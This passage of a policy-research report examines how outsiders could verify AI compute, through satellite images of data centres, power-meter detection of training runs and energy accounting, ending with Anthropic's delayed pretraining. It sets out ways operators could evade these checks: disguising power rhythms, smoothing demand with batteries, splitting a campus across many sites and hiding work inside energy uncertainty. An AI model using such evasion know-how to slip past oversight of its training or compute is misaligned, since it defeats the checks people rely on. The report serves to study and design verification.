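The evidence for this accuracy is fairly thin. Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had already tuned the model on the same reference data, after its early predictions had larger errors. The model could well do worse on a site with unfamiliar equipment.

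At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model returned an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. An error that large is easy to notice, but if the same mistake had inflated the estimate by only 50%, it might still be in the database.

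The cooling model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although one of them can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI therefore has to use other evidence for one of the world's largest builders of AI sites. It expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter, but new designs keep appearing. Envision, a Chinese company, is building an 800 MW campus in Inner Mongolia where all the servers share one water loop and there is no conventional central chiller plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The campus still has to release its heat, but a model fitted to today's chillers might misjudge the equipment that does this.

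Rankings can change within weeks. The latest figures put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, about a third more than in early November and well ahead of New Carlisle. Prometheus, which had dropped out of the top five, is back in fourth place. Some of these changes may reflect new equipment rather than revised estimates, but anyone who quotes a ranking should give its date.

### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that won't reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete, though it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. It also misses sites that no journalist, database or social media post has mentioned.

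Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 30 to 79% of the world's AI computing (90% confidence interval). For every 100 H100e in the database, there could be between 27 and 233 outside it. The database could therefore be missing only small sites, or it could be missing most of the world's AI computing.

The database is still a good guide to the largest sites, but it is a poor basis for any rule about the world's total AI computing. If several governments agreed to limit growth in that total to 20% in a year and it grew by 40%, nobody could prove it from these figures. Coverage rose from 44% in September to 46% in December, while Epoch AI added about a dozen sites, but this increase means little because it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

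### Checking announcements against construction

Satellite images are better for following construction than for measuring power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's project, compared images of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its builder, Khazna. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August.

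Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But its timetable also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to an initial phase due in December 2026. The images had already made the first date look impossible. A government that relied on press releases would have expected the site more than a year too early.

According to the same work, free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-metre pixels, are good enough to show land clearing. Identifying generators and cooling units takes pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers takes about 30 centimetres. A recent image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is a lot for a researcher but very little for a government. At $2,000 each, monthly images of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $2.4 million a year, though clouds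 would spoil some of them.

In images taken before the roof goes on, the foundations may also reveal how many rows of racks the builder has planned. Once the building is finished, its exterior changes little, so the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary images poorly suited to monitoring a site in operation. Heat-sensing satellites might do better. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on data centres.

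### Horinger, where permits are scarce

Epoch AI lists no permits among its evidence for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, so the site is a good test of how well capacity can be estimated from images without them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) started from high-resolution images of three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They concluded that the buildings in the northern zone probably held ordinary servers, because the roofs there had few cooling towers. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, and the model estimated their IT power at 286 MW.

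They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite records the different colours. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

The time between satellite images limits how precisely we can estimate when a building started running. Building 5 was still unfinished on 12 May and was running on 18 August. It could have started at almost any point in those 98 days, which is longer than the 90-day training run assumed for the test cases.

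Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area. This figure, which doesn't come from the images, lowers the estimate for all four buildings from 286 MW to 216 MW, including 170 MW for the three already running. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. Both normally power cooling as well as computers, so their capacities should exceed the IT power. They fit the 216 MW estimate better than 286 MW, although the generators would still be a little small.

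Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei equipped each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That comes to about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Even so, the main finding holds, because no plausible error would make Horinger's computing capacity comparable to Colossus 2's. Horinger has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, with a range of 3% to 13% across the interval. If the latest estimate for Colossus 2 is right, the central figure falls to 5.5%. But a regulator could not use an estimate this rough to determine whether Horinger was above or below a limit of 100,000 H100e.

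Horinger is weaker evidence that outsiders can find sites, because Huawei announced the campus and construction began after an official ceremony. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match it. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, in Ulanqab, has 123,000 H100e. It and Horinger together account for about a ninth of the 1.8 million H100e that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025, if that total includes smuggled chips. Most of the rest must be in smaller sites, outside China or in places that outsiders haven't found.

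### What images leave out

| Question | What images show | What else an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | The exact place, once someone knows roughly where to look | News, permits or a tip |
| How big is it? | IT power, usually within a factor of 1.4 | Permits or a chip count |
| When did it start? | A window between two pictures | Notices from the company or local government |
| Which chips does it have? | Nothing | Sales records or a disclosure |
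| Who uses it? | Nothing | Contracts or company filings |
| Is it training a model? | Nothing | Records from inside the site, or perhaps its power use |

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that these gaps limit the value of satellite images for tracking computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst accepts that nobody can see the chips but thinks independent evidence of construction and approximate size is still valuable. The two positions are compatible, because the images are more useful to a government that wants to know whether a large site exists than to one that wants to know what its owner is doing with it.

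The users of large sites are no easier to identify. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on the 221 MW site in Ulanqab, says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Even at the Omaha site, where Google owns everything, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. The buildings at Colossus 1 would have looked much the same in satellite images before and after Anthropic took over capacity there.

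### The three test cases

The single campus would be visible in satellite images as soon as its owner cleared the land, probably more than a year before the first chips arrived. An analyst could track each building's construction and estimate the site's power as the cooling units appeared. Because the owner is a known American company, permits and chip sales would help narrow the estimate. But the campus can perform 10²⁶ operations in 39 hours, so a training run of that size could start and finish between monthly pictures. A picture taken during the run would show the same spinning fans as one taken while the campus was answering customers' questions.

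Epoch AI's database would miss most of the scattered sites, because each has only a quarter of the power normally required for inclusion. Capacity is also harder to estimate in shared buildings. In early 2025 xAI had a cluster of about 12,400 chips in an Atlanta building that it shared with other tenants. According to Globaïa, the cluster needed about 17 MW, but observers could not measure this from the building's cooling equipment, which served all the tenants. Outsiders learned of the cluster when *Business Insider* reported on documents submitted to a local development authority. To find all forty sites, an observer would need similar documents for each one, and would then have to work out that they all had the same tenant.

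The foreign rental is close to the smallest site that anyone can reliably recognise from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit at about 10 MW, the same as the rental's IT power. The paper bases this on an experiment in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, but acknowledges that one small study can't fix the limit precisely. Recognising a building as a data centre also wouldn't reveal its Chinese tenant.

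Recognising a data centre in a picture is also much easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone can locate even very large sites, because the buildings can look too generic. A search from scratch would cover so many warehouses and factories that even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list to check.

### Could a state hide a gigawatt?

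Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, although they can't rule it out. The single campus has twelve times as much computing, and they did not analyse anything that large. They also say that active concealment needs more research. No published study settles whether such a campus could be hidden, but the physical evidence strongly suggests that it would be difficult.

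Heat is the hardest thing to conceal. If the single campus used cooling towers like Google's in Omaha, which remove about 30 MW each, it would need between 33 and 47 of them. A state could hide the towers with roofs or screens, but the hot air would still have to escape. Cooling with river or sea water instead would require large pipes and pumps, and would warm the water. The site would also need a substation or a power station, and its construction would probably be visible to satellites for over a year.

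The chips would also be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million H100e existed worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to a named owner. They expect that much of the remainder can be traced too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The single campus would need 1.2 million. Sales have grown a great deal since that count, so the number unaccounted for may also have grown.

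A state that makes its own chips could divert them before outsiders counted them, but if China filled a gigawatt site this way, other Chinese buyers would have to go without. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a gigawatt site full of Ascend chips would hold about 480,000 H100e, or nearly a year of Huawei's production at its late-2025 rate.

People also tell reporters about planned data centres. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab that isn't due to begin even partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028. Reporters learned of the plan from people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

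A gigawatt campus therefore probably could not stay hidden for long from a government looking for it. Concealing its purpose would be far easier. A state could build the campus openly, call it a commercial cloud site and use part of it for a secret project, which satellite images would not reveal. It could also split the gigawatt up like the scattered sites. Each would hold about 30,000 H100e, within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 in which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility. With Rubin chips, each would hold nearly 90,000 H100e and look the same from above.

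## Power meters as a check on what a data centre is doing

Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but not what its chips are doing. An electricity meter on the site's supply can show more. A verifier (an outside party that checks whether a company keeps its commitments) might want to find out three things about a known site.

| Question | What the verifier needs | How good the answer is |
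|---|---|---|
| Is the site running? | Average power over an hour or so | Reliable |
| Is it training a model or serving one? | Several power readings every second | Good in simulations, untested at large sites |
| How many operations did it perform? | Total energy, and the energy each operation used | Poor |

It is easy to tell whether a site is running, because busy chips draw several times as much power as idle ones. An NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, draws between 63 and 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts when fully loaded. High power use alone doesn't prove the site is doing AI work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar.

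A meter can also confirm that a site is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a fallback for international agreements. If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the operator would turn those chips off and the inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. The inspectors would need a meter on every power supply, including on-site generators and batteries.

### The rhythm of a training run

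To tell training from inference, a verifier can look for the power swings of synchronous training, in which chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Published measurements suggest that this cycle repeats about once a second, that calculation takes up 55 to 80% of it, and that power falls by about 30% during the exchange. At the single campus, the GPUs' power would drop by about 170 MW and recover about once a second.

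Engineers can calculate how strongly a site's power use varies at each frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A regular cycle produces a narrow peak, called a line. Inference produces no line, because users' requests arrive at random and the software keeps adding new requests to the work in progress and removing finished ones. Its power use still fluctuates, sometimes more than in training, but the fluctuations are spread over a wide range of frequencies.

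The meter has to be fast enough to record the cycle. If it averages over a full second, the high and low phases of a one-second cycle cancel out. A utility's hourly record can show that the site is running but is too coarse to show the cycle.

### Detecting training in simulated data

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow faint signals. It works in four steps:

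1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each piece, calculate how far the power variation at each of 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, stands above the typical level.
3. Find the path from piece to piece that stays on the strongest frequencies. Its score is its average height above the typical level, minus a penalty for each jump between frequencies.
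4. Report training if the score is above a level that only 1% of inference records reach.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because one overheated chip or congested network link slows every other chip, sometimes for hours. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. The path method, which follows the frequency as it changes, found at least 96% at every level of drift the researchers tried.

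The method was tested on simulated power records. In half of them, one large training run used 90% of the computing power and eight smaller jobs shared the rest. In the other half, inference replaced the large run. The method worked as long as the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. A meter that filtered out fast changes before taking its readings would need to take about 3.4 a second.

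A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous use, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an honest site would set off about three false alarms. The researchers therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day in a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If a verifier restarted that test every day at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, it would get about one false alarm every ten days, which inspectors could probably follow up.

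In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. These figures provide such rates, but only for simulated data.

### What a disguise costs

An operator could try to hide training by making its power draw less regular. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise, and most either failed or slowed the training badly. The most effective one hid 73% of five-minute periods from the detector. The day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, half of those within about an hour. Nearly all of the other 13% would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched.

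In a small experiment, a run disguised this way also needed 93% more compute than an ordinary one to reach the same result. At that rate, a 90-day run on the single campus would take 174 days, a serious delay when rivals are only months apart. But a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 75 hours instead of 39, which a determined company might well accept. The delay would therefore deter companies from hiding a frontier run much more than from hiding one just above the American threshold.

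The estimate of the penalty comes from a model with 30 million weights, trained on a single chip. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model, or whether a better disguise exists.

### How a real site could differ

The study's main weakness is that it has no measurements from a large data centre, because companies keep them private. The simulated training records are based on published data about chips and sites. The simulated inference records have less support, since they come from a model that the researchers built themselves and haven't checked against real records.

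Tests on real hardware have given encouraging results, but they measured power much closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp, whose work Kimpson and colleagues cite, identified training with 97% accuracy by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cables and taking 10 million readings a second. A meter at the site's entrance measures the combined power of thousands of chips, which gives far less detail.

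Some legitimate work other than training also draws power in a regular rhythm. A company testing a model on a large batch of questions may repeat the same calculation at steady intervals, and so may servers that only process users' prompts. A GPU's own power controls can also produce a regular pattern, as the researchers found on an A100. A detection therefore doesn't prove that a data centre is training a model, but it is a reason to ask questions.

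Batteries are a harder problem because a large enough one between the meter and the computers could flatten the swings in power use completely. Operators also have an innocent reason to install one, since the swings can destabilise the grid. The verifier could put a meter between the battery and the computers, but if the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier would have to work much closer to the chips.

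The detector as tested might also miss the largest training runs because their steps take too long. It looks for cycles lasting between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, while the 90-day run across scattered sites described earlier takes about 7.3 seconds per step. The researchers say a verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer pieces of the record, but they haven't published results for this.

The method also doesn't fully cover reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference and would probably produce power readings like those of other inference.

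### Why energy doesn't reveal the number of operations

A meter might seem able to count a run's operations, because every operation uses energy. The relationship is simple:

Total energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

A power meter gives only total energy use. To work out the number of operations, the verifier has to know the energy per operation and the overhead, both of which depend on choices the operator makes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found that it ranged from 0.79 trillionths of a joule for 8-bit multiplication of zeros to 19.5 trillionths for 32-bit multiplication of more demanding numbers. One kilowatt-hour could therefore represent anything from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a 25-fold range.

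Most of that range comes from the number format. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule. The remaining factor of two comes almost entirely from the data, because some numbers make more of a chip's transistors switch than others.

This uncertainty limits what the verifier can rule out. Suppose a company declares work that takes up 42% of a chip's 16-bit capacity. The chip could have done that work at the low end of the energy range while the verifier has to allow for the high end. The difference could have powered hidden work, which might use as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule per operation:

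- Hidden work that uncertainty about the declared work allows: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90 of the chip's capacity.
- Hidden work that uncertainty about overhead allows: about 0.26.
- Total that the energy record cannot exclude: about 1.16.

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. An A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in the free 58% of the time it can perform 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could 16-bit operations in the full period. The two limits meet at this point, which makes 1.16 the worst case. Meter readings therefore can't rule out 16% more hidden operations than the chip could perform if it did only 16-bit work.

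The true figure may be lower, because it's unclear whether one schedule could combine all the conditions that favour the cheater. On real chips, the researchers found pairs of runs that used the same energy even though one included hidden work worth 0.41 of capacity. The true figure therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, which is too much uncertainty for enforcing a compute threshold either way.

Further checks and assumptions reduce the worst case considerably. The table's last column shows each result applied to the single campus. This assumes that the A100 figures also hold for the campus's GB200s, which nobody has tested.

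| What the verifier can check or assume | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity | Single campus over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations |
| It also re-runs the declared work and knows the chips' clock speed | 0.34 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Hidden work also uses as much energy per operation as parts of a real language model | 0.071 | 6.6 × 10²⁶ |
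| The chips also stay warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |

The last two rows depend on assumptions about the cheater as well as on checks. The second row requires the verifier to know the clock speed, which no outside party can yet measure reliably. Re-running the work without knowing the clock speed would leave the worst case at about 1.

Over 90 days, 5.9% of a gigawatt site's computing is slightly more than Grok 4's training compute and over five times the American threshold. At the foreign rental, the same percentage is only 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. A method with a fixed percentage error could miss ten times as much computing at a 10 GW site as at a 1 GW site, so it becomes less useful as sites grow.

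### What a meter can enforce

The two studies are consistent because they use different information from the same meter. Detection relies on the pattern of power use over time, and more hours of observation usually provide more evidence. A longer record doesn't help with counting, which relies on total energy, because the uncertainty grows along with the total.

A verifier could therefore use a meter to check a promise that a site will only run inference. A promise to keep a training run below 10²⁶ operations would be much harder to check, because the verifier expects to see the rhythm at any site that has permission to train and can't tell from it how large the model is.

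The length of a run limits how many operations it can perform, and a verifier who knows which chips the site has can calculate that limit. The total cannot exceed the chips' peak speed multiplied by the run's duration. The single campus would need at least 12 hours to reach 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, so the limit could not rule out that total for a longer run there. The foreign rental would need at least 48 days. If a trusted meter there recorded a training rhythm for only three weeks, the tenant could not have reached 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in that run.

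| | Single campus | Scattered sites | Foreign rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could allow a meter | The owner | Forty landlords | The owner or the host government |
| What it could add | Whether a site-wide training run is under way | Whether the sites are working in step | Whether the tenant is training, and for how long |
| Main gap | The size of the run | Any site without a meter | The tenant's identity |

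Meters could be especially useful at the scattered sites. If all forty train one model in step, their power use should rise and fall together, so comparing their records could link buildings that share no lease or permit. This might work even if the buildings have other tenants, because in the simulations the detector found every undisguised run, even when the run used only a fifth of the measured computing power. But researchers have not tested the method across several sites, and the detector would need to be modified for the slow 7.3-second steps.

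### Other checks inside a data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists other ways to check what a data centre is doing, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. Most of these methods give more detail than a power meter but require the verifier to trust the operator's equipment or staff.

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | The provider keeps them, and they cover only its own sites | In use |
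| Software that classifies jobs | Which jobs look like training | A customer may disguise a job | Works where providers cooperate |
| Chip logs | Operations, memory use and data traffic | The owner controls the chip's software | Counters exist, but secure versions don't |
| Network monitoring | How much data the chips exchange | A verifier needs access to the cables or the operator's records | Providers record traffic, while independent monitors are a proposal |
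| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | It can't find undeclared jobs | A proposal |
| Inspectors | Equipment, records and staff accounts | Staff may mislead them | Possible now, with the operator's consent |

Secure chip logs would come closest to counting operations directly. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software could alter the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. On that estimate, a treaty signed in 2027 could not rely on secure logs until the 2030s.

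A power meter can't confirm that a company did the training it declared, but re-running part of that work can. The company would save copies of its model during training, and the verifier would repeat some of the steps on its own computers to see whether it got the same results. The meter is still useful because it may reveal a training run that the company never declared.

Inspectors are the most popular option. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include inspections at short notice. Four include measurements outside the chip, such as power metering, and three include re-running declared work. Inspectors need no new technology, and they can ask why a meter recorded something unexpected. They are also the most intrusive option, because a company has to let outsiders near its model weights and trade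 secrets.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

A delay is much harder to check than a shutdown, as a recent example shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic at least six more weeks to work on security and alignment. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells.

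An outsider would learn nothing about the delay by checking whether Anthropic's data centres were running, because the sites still have customers to serve and can use the postponed run's capacity for other work.

Fast power meters at every site would help more, but they would still detect training during Anthropic's delay, because experiments and further training of existing models can produce the same rhythm as the postponed run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic did not stop its research and development. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic trains and runs its most sensitive models on the same set of restricted clusters, so even a meter on those clusters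 would record both kinds of work together.

The size of the power swings might be a better clue. A run that used the whole campus would move its power by about 170 MW at each step, while an experiment on 2% of the chips would move it by 3 or 4 MW. If none of Anthropic's sites showed a large, regular swing for six weeks, and no batteries were smoothing their demand, a verifier could reasonably conclude that no run on that scale was under way. But the verifier would need a complete list of sites, and Anthropic rents computing from many companies.

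Total energy would be little use for detecting a run of 10²⁶ operations. In six weeks, a site like the single campus could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations at 30% utilisation. The run would account for less than 4% of that, which is smaller than the worst-case uncertainty even with all the extra checks and assumptions.

Evaluators working inside the company could confirm much more than power meters can. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. They could read the records of jobs on each cluster, compare them with the research plans and ask staff what had started and when. They would first need to agree with Anthropic on what counts as pretraining the next model, because a small trial of its design could be either ordinary research or the start of the pretraining run.

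The same problem will return when the delay ends. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Without access to the company's records, an outsider could not tell whether the run had started on time, early or not at all. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November, so shareholders could sue over a false statement, which is some reason to believe what the company says. A Chinese developer deciding whether to slow down in return would probably want stronger evidence, but for now it would have to rely on Anthropic and the evaluators Anthropic chose to admit.
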